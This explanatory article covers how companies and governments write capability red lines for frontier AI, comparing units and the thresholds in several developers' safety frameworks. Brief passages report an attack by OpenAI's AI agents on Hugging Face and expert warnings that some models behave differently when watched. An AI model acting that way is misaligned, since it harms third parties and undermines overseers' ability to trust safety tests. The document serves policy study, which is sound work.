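# How governments and companies draft capability red lines for frontier AI, and the developer's role in setting them

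## What is a capability red line, and what does it trigger?

A capability red line is a stated level of ability or danger at which a company or government must delay, restrict or stop an AI model. In the standard example, once a model can substantially help someone trying to make a biological weapon, the company that built it must not release it until certain protections are in place. Companies wrote most of the existing red lines for themselves. In 2026 governments began to draft their own, with many of the same companies taking part.

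Red lines apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A model's developer is the company that trains it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Developers do not add abilities individually, and they often learn what a new model can do only by testing it, so rules about abilities depend in practice on tests.

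A capability threshold is a red line defined by something a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes such thresholds as things a system might do, or help someone do, that could meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A safeguard makes harm less likely without removing the ability from the model. Examples include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and securing its weights against theft.

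Developers state their thresholds, and what they will do when a model reaches them, in published policies known as safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. These policies are not law, and Anthropic calls its own, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a "voluntary framework". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, calls a key part of these policies "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model reaches a threshold, the developer takes a step it named in advance.

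A company's capability threshold is usually weaker than the phrase "red line" suggests, because a model may pass it if the safeguards are ready. Campaigners for an international agreement use the phrase for flat prohibitions. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the AI policy site of the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation), defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" and calls for proof in advance that a system will not cross them. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still planned to release the model, with stronger safeguards.

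### The five parts of a red line

To be usable, a capability red line must specify what to measure, what level is too high, who does the measuring, who decides that the model has reached that level, and what happens if it has. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, in the April 2025 version of its framework, specifies all five.

OpenAI measures how much a model helps a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat. Helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent falls under the higher Critical threshold.

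The level is "meaningful counterfactual assistance". "Counterfactual" means that only the extra help counts, so OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model that repeats what a search engine would have found in 2021 stays under the line, even if its answers look alarming. OpenAI gives no number for "meaningful", which is typical. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop on the subject, describes company thresholds as largely qualitative.

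Vague wording makes a red line hard to test. The essay on the OECD site recommends marking out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. It contrasts a ban on "power-seeking" by an AI system, which might cover even a persuasive answer, with a ban on a system copying itself without human approval, which involves actions a tester can identify. "Meaningful assistance" seems easier to test for than power-seeking but harder than self-copying.

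OpenAI runs its own automated tests before deployment, and for each one it sets in advance a score that would indicate the model may have crossed a red line. The biological tests cover five stages of making and using a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, because an attacker might find a way past the refusals. It still treats the results as a lower bound, since people may later find ways to get more out of the model. The company can add laboratory studies or bring in outside evaluators, but it promises outside evaluation only where it judges deeper testing warranted, and then only "when available and feasible".

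OpenAI also decides internally whether a model has crossed the threshold. Test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the business. The group makes the determination by applying "holistic judgment" to all the evidence, so a score above the preset mark is not enough on its own. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

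Before OpenAI releases a model that reaches the High level to outsiders, it must have security controls and safeguards against misuse, both at a standard it also labels High. The Safety Advisory Group judges separately what the model could do without these protections and whether the risk that remains with them is low enough. At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

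How firm is that "must"? If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to lower its own requirements, on condition that it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. A company can also rewrite its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold. (The breach was an attack in July by OpenAI's own AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.)

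### What companies and states can do when a model crosses a line

The mildest response is to add safeguards. For its threshold on helping beginners with chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic maintains classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content) and pays outsiders who find ways around them. A stricter response is to restrict the release, offering the model or its most dangerous functions only to users the developer has reason to trust.

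A developer can also withhold a finished model. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was pausing internal training or holding back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

A delay can also come earlier, before a model exists. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would put off the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called this substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he also said that no specific security incident or concern lay behind the decision.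 By his account, then, the company chose to delay without a crossed threshold forcing it to. A halt of the kind OpenAI attaches to its Critical level, by contrast, has no end date and lasts until a set condition is met.

A company can also act before it has proof that a model has crossed a red line. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out a crossing on further tests. Two weeks before OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, it had only preliminary evidence. OpenAI cited that evidence and the Hugging Face attack in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) as reasons to strengthen its safeguards urgently.

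Governments can impose similar steps by law, and they have some powers that companies lack. They can make testing mandatory before release and restrict exports, so that a developer may sell a model at home but not send its weights to certain countries. A court can order a developer to suspend a model, and a legislature can ban a type of model or use.

In the United States, much of this remains a proposal. In his announcement, Amodei called for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license, and for blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill on what the government could stop. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*.

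The existing federal arrangements are voluntary. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials had not released it. The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

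The government has acted without a statute on thresholds. Gantt (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* that the government forced Anthropic to disable its newest models in June 2026. The company replied that such limits should come from statute, through an open and fair process based on technical facts.

### Limits on ability and limits on use

Gantt's essay is mainly about another dispute between Anthropic and the government, and the "red lines" in its title are restrictions on use rather than capability thresholds. The US Department of Defense had come to rely on Claude in military and intelligence systems. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to power autonomous lethal weapons, and the company refused to remove these restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic a supply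 chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign firms such as Huawei. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

Those terms did not depend on how capable Claude was. A model far below every threshold for weapons or hacking might still be good enough to sift through surveillance records. A capability limit binds the developer, usually before release, and relies on evidence from tests of the model, while a use limit binds the customer and relies on evidence of what the customer does with the model after the sale. Gantt doubts that Anthropic could gather evidence of use in some classified settings, and he expects that courts would hesitate to enforce the terms against a president's military operations.

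Laws also set limits on use. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, bans public social scoring regardless of how capable the system is. The essay on the OECD site adds limits on behaviour, such as requiring a system to refuse every request for help with biological weapons. A model can meet that requirement and still be over a capability threshold, because the threshold concerns what the model could do if its refusals failed.

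Gantt agrees with Anthropic about surveillance and weapons and calls the supply-chain designation an abuse of power, but he objects to a private company making the choice. Voters cannot remove Anthropic's leaders, who could quietly revise the terms, and he fears that legislators will feel less pressure to act if a contract already appears to set the limits. Defenders of the company answer that Congress is dysfunctional and that waiting for it to act is unrealistic. Gantt's objection also applies somewhat to voluntary capability thresholds, since the public has no more control over those, although in setting them the company is at least restricting its own conduct and not the government's.

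### Why governments need developers in the drafting

A legislature that took Gantt's advice could write a ban on domestic surveillance with little help from an AI company, but it would find a capability threshold much harder to write alone. The kind of testing OpenAI describes requires a version of the model with its refusals removed, preferably before the public has any access. Only the developer can supply that version when the weights are secret.

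Developers also hold the test results and the internal records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers could make that estimate because Anthropic had invited them to review internal data and interview staff, as WPXI reported.

Some thresholds hardly make sense without such access. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that automates AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include automation. An official who wanted to put either test into law would need to know how the company's research works and what it costs.

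The remaining reason is expertise, though even the developers are uncertain. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. A government department working alone is unlikely to do better, except where the state has knowledge that companies lack. Nuclear weapons are one such case. OpenAI accepts that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, and it plans to consult the US government on the risk.

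None of this requires developers to choose where a line falls. The essay on the OECD site proposes that policymakers, regulators and experts draw the boundaries, and that developers prove their systems stay inside them. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) observes that companies have largely defined the thresholds so far, and argues that government, academia and civil society should determine and oversee them. But a government can hardly write a workable threshold without the companies that train the models. Those companies stand to lose money whenever a threshold delays or stops a release, which gives them a reason to want it high, vague or under their own control.

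## In what units can a red line be written?

The unit partly determines how much freedom a developer has to set a red line high or leave it vague. A count of training computations leaves little to interpretation, "meaningful assistance" leaves a good deal, and a probability of disaster leaves more still, because somebody has to estimate it. Units also differ in how early they give warning. An official can ask about computation before a model exists but can count deaths only after they occur. The units that give the earliest warning tend to be the least closely tied to harm.

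### Compute and company size

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Crossing that threshold brings extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, but does not by itself prohibit the model. Developers can forecast compute before training starts, so a compute threshold can give warning before there is a model to test. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend compute only as a first filter, because it is a rough guide to a model's capabilities and an even rougher guide to its risks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using compute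 thresholds to trigger a pause, on the grounds that they are objective and allow early action.

*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways developers can build a strong model below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and spending more compute when the model answers questions. Existing thresholds don't count the compute used to answer questions. An ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, ten times the EU's threshold, might take only 10²⁴, a tenth of the threshold, in a model that makes many attempts. Regulators also depend on the figures developers report, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no regime with an independent technical means of checking them.

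A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. The European Commission can change the threshold without a full parliamentary vote, and it can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should do this for ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. An older model can lose the classification when stronger ones appear, even if its own risks are unchanged, because the Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls this the "moving target problem".

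California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses company size as well as compute. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and separately defines "large" developers as those with annual gross revenues above $500 million. Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts, and the rule spares small firms some paperwork. But revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a particular model is, so a start-up with a dangerous model and few customers would escape the heavier duties. Compute and revenue can determine which developers a rule covers, but deciding when to hold back a model requires a more direct measure of danger.

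### Capability

Red lines are usually written as capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found them in nine of twelve company policies. The Emirati company G42, for example, sets its biological threshold at enabling "an individual with only introductory biology experience in developing a biological weapon". Evaluators have to measure how much the model adds to such a person's abilities. They can do this during training or between training and release.

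*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) usefully suggests that any such wording should lead several evaluators with the same resources to the same verdict. G42's phrase probably fails this standard, because "enabling" could mean anything from providing a good reading list to supervising someone step by step.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cyber threshold that comes closer. A model crosses the line if it completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network at least once in a number of trials fixed in advance. No model had completed the attack before 2026. In April of that year, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six.

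The proposal fixes the budget at 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) because success keeps rising with the budget, with no sign of levelling off. Without a fixed budget, a developer could stay under the line by testing with fewer tokens. Anterola and colleagues also require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that a single lucky run can't decide the result. But with the type of interval they chose, one success is enough to meet that requirement.

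Capability tests go out of date as models master them. Anterola and colleagues rejected one hacking benchmark because models already scored about 93%. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is meant to keep red lines beyond what models can already do. METR reports that developers who sign the code must define at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached.

Even a perfect test would not measure how likely anyone is to cause harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticizes company thresholds on these grounds, because they mostly capture whether a harm is possible. Suppose a weapons plot has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success, so the whole plot succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that makes one stage certain to succeed has shown a striking ability, but it raises the plot's chance of success to only about 6%. Anterola and colleagues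 reason this way about biological weapons, where models already help a great deal with planning but the physical stages hold attackers back. They caution that simple multiplication understates attackers' chances if they can choose among several routes at a stage.

### Risk and expected harm

A risk threshold also specifies likelihood. Koessler and colleagues offer a template: the likelihood of criminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Developers have been slow to supply such numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance fully in numbers. Governments have done little better, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which found no major framework that defines "acceptable risk" in measurable terms. For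 a complete example, one has to look to aviation, where the US standard limits the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour.

The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is expected harm:

expected harm = probability of the harm × size of the harm

Where a model could cause several kinds of harm, the evaluator multiplies the size of each harm by its probability and adds up the results. A risk threshold sets a maximum for this total. With a maximum of $500 million a year, a regulator would tolerate a $20 billion loss only up to a probability of 2.5% a year, because 2.5% of $20 billion is $500 million.

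Anterola and colleagues split the probability into parts that evaluators can estimate separately. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the average loss. They suppose that without AI there are 80 million password-stealing attempts a year, with one in ten succeeding and each success costing $10,000, which totals $80 billion. They repeat the calculation with AI and subtract the first figure from the second, so that the threshold covers only the harm that AI adds. Finally, they adjust for access with a factor that equals 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's servers, falls when only vetted customers can, and can exceed 1 when the developer publishes the weights.

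Such an estimate can be ready before release. The easiest way to evade the threshold is to estimate low, since halving any one factor halves the result. The estimate also goes out of date when attackers or defences change, even if the model stays the same.

Whoever writes the threshold must also settle its scope. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month limit would fit the business cycle but miss biological weapons that take years to develop. They also want increases in risk stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

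### Harm, and why two rules can disagree

A harm threshold gives only the size of the damage. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk partly as a risk of "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Three invented models can show how this compares with a limit on expected loss, assuming that all the losses fall within one year.

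| Model | What it causes in a year | Expected loss | Over $1 billion from a single incident? | Expected loss over $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A 1% chance of a $20 billion loss | $200 million | Yes | No |
| B | One certain loss of $900 million | $900 million | No | Yes |
| C | Forty certain losses of $100 million each | $4 billion | No | Yes |

The two rules give opposite answers for every model. By largest single loss, A is the worst and C the mildest, and ranking by expected loss reverses the order. The single-incident rule depends only on the size of the biggest event, regardless of how likely it is or how many others there are. Under the expected-loss rule, a 1% chance of losing $20 billion is equal to a certain loss of $200 million.

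Neither rule is simply mistaken. A society may find it much harder to recover from one $20 billion disaster than from smaller losses spread over many years, which is a reason to be stricter about A than its expected loss alone would justify. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators elsewhere often handle this by setting separate limits for events of different sizes. A rule that capped expected loss at $500 million and the yearly chance of any loss above $10 billion at 0.1% would catch all three models.

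Model C resembles what Anterola and colleagues estimate for real cybercrime. They put the extra harm from open public access to a model like Mythos Preview at about $68 billion a year, of which 73% comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware. Few of those crimes would individually cause close to $1 billion in harm. The total is very rough because the inputs are the researchers' own guesses, scaled to an estimate of all cybercrime losses that runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even with the lowest estimate of losses, the total stays well above $1 billion.

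Developers could also argue about what counts as one incident. If one piece of malware cost forty companies $100 million each, a court could treat the losses as a single $4 billion incident or as forty separate incidents, each below the threshold.

The table applies the single-incident rule to losses that a model could cause. If the rule required an actual loss, Model A would have a 99% chance of not crossing it in its first year. SB 53 avoids this by referring to a "foreseeable and material risk". "Foreseeable" extends the definition to a disaster that a developer could have anticipated but that has not yet happened. Neither adjective sets a minimum probability, so a lawyer could still dispute whether 1% a year is material.

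"Imminent" is narrower, because it requires the harm to be close in time. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature. The $20 billion loss from Model A is foreseeable every year, but it becomes imminent only when someone is about to attack. A law that let officials act only against imminent harm would leave them very little time.

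### Behaviour, incidents and trends

Some red lines concern what a system does. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that the concerns of current red-line initiatives include unauthorised self-replication, deception and power-seeking. A 2024 statement by Western and Chinese scientists, reproduced in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), includes the line "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence." To apply that line, someone has to record what the system did and decide what "unduly" means.

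A test may reveal the behaviour before release; otherwise the warning comes when the system does it in the world. A test that finds nothing is weak evidence that the system won't do it. At a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, summarised in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, participants warned that some models act differently when they detect that someone is watching. Using incidents requires no forecast, and The Future Society suggests using incident records to set and revise other red lines.

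A red line can also be defined by a trend. For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a limit on the pace of progress, under which a developer's models must not improve at five or more times the earlier rate over three months or longer. They chose the figure to reconcile OpenAI's threshold with Anthropic's, which refers to a doubling. Three months at five times the normal pace yields twelve more months of progress than usual, as does a year at double the pace.

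They tested the rule with Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks. Between Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview 134 days later, the score rose from 145 to 161, or about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress had sped up by a factor of 2.7, which did not cross the red line.

The rule measures past gains, and Mythos Preview could not have contributed to gains that came before it. The rule also uses release dates, so a developer could make its progress look slower by delaying a model's release. And a jump in the score could come from a larger computing budget rather than automated research.

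### Capability relative to safeguards

The last kind of red line requires a model's protections to keep up with its abilities, rather than setting a fixed limit on those abilities. Meta's policy, as METR quotes it, is to stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold "and cannot be mitigated". METR counted eight company policies with conditions for halting development and nine with conditions for halting release.

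This kind of line stays useful longer than a fixed number because it allows stronger models as safeguards improve. But evaluators have to measure both the model's capabilities and its safeguards, and they can't give a warning until both measurements are done. A developer can also appear to stay under the line by overrating its safeguards. Anterola and colleagues calculate that, in their cyber example, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what open public access gives them to bring the expected harm below $1 billion a year. They offer this as a target for auditors and do not claim that any existing system meets it.

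A developer can also compare its model with its rivals' models and count only the risk that its own release adds. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company assumes the others will be reckless, its own recklessness will appear to add little risk.

### What experts want from a threshold

The survey by Schuett and colleagues, of GovAI, the OECD and Oxford, gives some idea of which units experts favour. In September and October 2024 they invited 379 people from the OECD's network of AI experts and from leading research institutions and companies. The 166 who took part came in roughly equal numbers from academia, government, business and civil society. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Forty-five people took part in a separate public consultation.

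Respondents most strongly supported letting outsiders verify thresholds (1.56). They also wanted thresholds to be future-proof, meaning regularly updated (1.47), and enforceable by governments (1.46). They wanted thresholds to be justified (1.42) and to allow for uncertainty (1.38). Support was weaker for making thresholds quantitative, or at least expressing them as ranges (0.62), and nearly a third of respondents were neutral on this.

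Compute is easier to verify than most units, yet it divided respondents more than anything else in the survey. Support for using it in some thresholds averaged 0.28, compared with 1.13 for capability and 1.07 for risk. Business respondents averaged −0.17 on using compute even to identify models for closer scrutiny, while the other sectors averaged 0.79. Business respondents were also less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 compared with 1.33). Only about a fifth of respondents worked in business, so the gaps between sectors are based on few people's answers.

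Respondents were also split on whether crossing a capability threshold should pause development. They agreed much more about who should not set the thresholds. Having companies alone set them received the lowest score of all, −1.43, and governments alone scored −0.42. Panels that include both, along with academics, civil society and affected people, scored 1.08. The researchers did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they concede that this may have made thresholds seem desirable.

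### For and against numerical limits

Koessler and colleagues make the fullest case for stating acceptable risk as a number. A company that commits to a limit before estimating the risk can less easily decide afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable. A common unit also lets a developer compare dangers, so it does not spend heavily on a small cyber risk while neglecting a larger biological one. Finally, a regulator can set the limit and let the company find the cheapest way to meet it.

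Their main argument against risk thresholds is that the estimates are unreliable. There is little data from past incidents, and companies know the models while governments know more about the attackers. A company that gains from a low estimate can exploit the uncertainty, and a precise figure may make a guess look more reliable than it is. Somebody also has to decide how to value a human life, although companies already do this implicitly whenever they release a risky model. Some participants at the London meeting also worried that demands for quantifiable evidence would leave slow psychological harms unaddressed. The survey respondents were evenly balanced on whether a breached risk threshold should automatically block a release, with an average score of 0.00.

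Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise. Developers would choose an acceptable level of risk, trace how a model could lead to harm, and then work out the level of capability at which the risk would become too high. That level would become the capability threshold, and developers would rely mainly on it in release decisions.

The attempt by Anterola and colleagues two years later shows the current limits of this approach. In cybersecurity, they had crime statistics and repeatable tests, and they found that open access to the strongest models exceeded their limit across the whole range of baseline estimates. They still based their proposed capability line on the first complete attacks rather than on the dollar figures. In biology, they could not produce a number, because sophisticated modern attacks are too rare to show how often they succeed or to check an estimate against. A biological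 red line therefore still has to describe what a model can do, in words that someone must interpret.

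## How did developers come to write the thresholds?

The idea of writing thresholds down came from outside the companies, from METR, which introduced the concept of a frontier safety policy in 2023. Anthropic tried it that September with version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models and safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), each with a list of required controls. Anthropic named in advance the tests that would show a model had reached a threshold, and committed to running them every three months. OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024 with the first of the four versions of its framework listed in its *Frontier Safety*.

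Governments took up the practice later that month. At the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish safety frameworks and to say which risks they would treat as intolerable. Companies were to set these thresholds "with input from trusted actors" (quoted by Newman and colleagues). So the companies would write the thresholds, and others could advise. The phrase does not specify who counts as trusted or what a company must do with advice it dislikes. Four more companies signed later, but in December 2025 METR counted only twelve published policies.

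California's legislature then built on the same arrangement. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, which must describe its thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A company must now have a policy and follow it, but it still chooses the thresholds. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match the California law and the EU's code of practice, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic also deals with statutory definitions in separate documents, and in its own policy it uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning of the term.

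### The thresholds at three developers

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It traces the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from April 2026, but the table uses Google DeepMind's 2025 wordings, as METR and Newman and colleagues report them. Anthropic's wordings are from version 3.4 of its own framework, which took effect on 8 July 2026, and OpenAI's are from version 2 of its framework, dated April 2025.

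| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Lower: can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use potentially catastrophic weapons. Upper: can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that new weapons require | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats. Critical: an expert can develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or a model with laboratory equipment can make a threat unaided | Help for "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
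| Cyber | No threshold | High: automates whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of operationally relevant flaws. Critical: makes "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Help with high-impact attacks that cuts their cost by a factor of ten or more |
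| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly through automation | High: like giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Critical: "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A set of levels for machine-learning research |
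| Response | Biology: maintain the current ASL-3 protections and extend them to more uses. AI research: security projects, logs of all critical development work, external review | High: security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before release (biology and cyber). Critical: "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Protections that begin before a model reaches the level, and conditions for halting release and development |
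| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | The company, by internal judgment |

(A zero-day exploit is a way of using a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.)

The companies measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. For its upper biological threshold, Anthropic uses a world with the best AI models of 2023. Help that a 2023 chatbot could give therefore counts towards OpenAI's threshold but not towards Anthropic's upper one.

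Anthropic's upper threshold is otherwise unusually specific. It concerns a team with, for example, millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading programmes. Without the model, such a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least comparable to COVID-19. OpenAI's Critical level covers similar capabilities, but OpenAI must halt development at that level, whereas Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon.

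Anthropic describes a stricter standard in a column of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to meet on its own. Under that standard, a developer whose model reaches the upper biological threshold would need a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not get catastrophic help from the model, whether by tricking it or by stealing its weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND.

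The three differ most in the cyber row. METR listed cyber operations among the dangers covered by Anthropic's policy in 2025, but version 3.4 has no threshold for them. If Anthropic had trained Astra, the model's hacking ability alone would not have crossed any threshold in Anthropic's table. Anthropic describes the policy as deliberately incomplete and handles other risks elsewhere, for instance in its usage policy.

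For automated research, both companies use a rate of progress, and "double" means more than it may appear to. Anthropic gives an example in which developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make three times better use of it, so that effective computing power grows ninefold. Progress at double the rate would fit two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

Effective computing power would therefore have to grow about 81-fold in a year, rather than 18-fold. Anthropic compares the pace of progress with both the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI and the pace it would otherwise expect. OpenAI always compares it with 2024. OpenAI also has a lower level for AI research, at which it requires only stronger security.

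At Anthropic, the people who apply the policy also propose changes to it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for release or development. The officer also settles questions of interpretation. The two propose amendments, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a similar double role, since it also approves the accounts of how harm could happen that the thresholds are based on. Google DeepMind added a governance section in April 2026, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls it thin and finds little external accountability.

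### Twelve policies and no common scale

METR's comparison suggests that companies agree more on what a policy should cover than on where the lines should be. All twelve policies include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and provisions for revising the policy, and eleven include protection of the model weights. However, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds in METR's sense. Seven policies commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. Without this, a model can easily test below a threshold that its full abilities would cross. The count includes Anthropic's 2025 policy, which was rewritten in February 2026.

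The same label can mean different things at different companies. Microsoft and OpenAI both have levels called High and Critical for weapons. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled attacker making a known weapon. OpenAI would rate that model High, because it reserves Critical for new threats and for models that can make a biological weapon without human help. Meta sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Read literally, this could mean that a dangerous ability stops counting once another company's model offers it too.

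The companies borrow from each other. OpenAI acknowledges that two kinds of its internal report, one on a model's abilities and one on its safeguards, parallel those in Anthropic's policy. It also drew partly on Meta's framework for its five criteria for which dangers get a threshold. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, and new compared with what existing tools allow, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Google DeepMind writes that a broader conversation about such frameworks informed its own.

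Developers can discuss thresholds through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI lists it, alongside academics, independent experts and the US government, as a source of feedback on which abilities carry a risk of severe harm. This feedback is about what to track, and the resulting policies still have different baselines and levels. Newman and colleagues doubt that cross-industry initiatives can count as independent, since the leading developers provide nearly all their funding. A shared threshold from such a body would make companies easier to compare, but the industry would still be setting it.

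### How the lines have moved

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. The first revision, version 2.0, replaced tests named in advance with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The revision also extended the testing interval to six months, because the shorter interval had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

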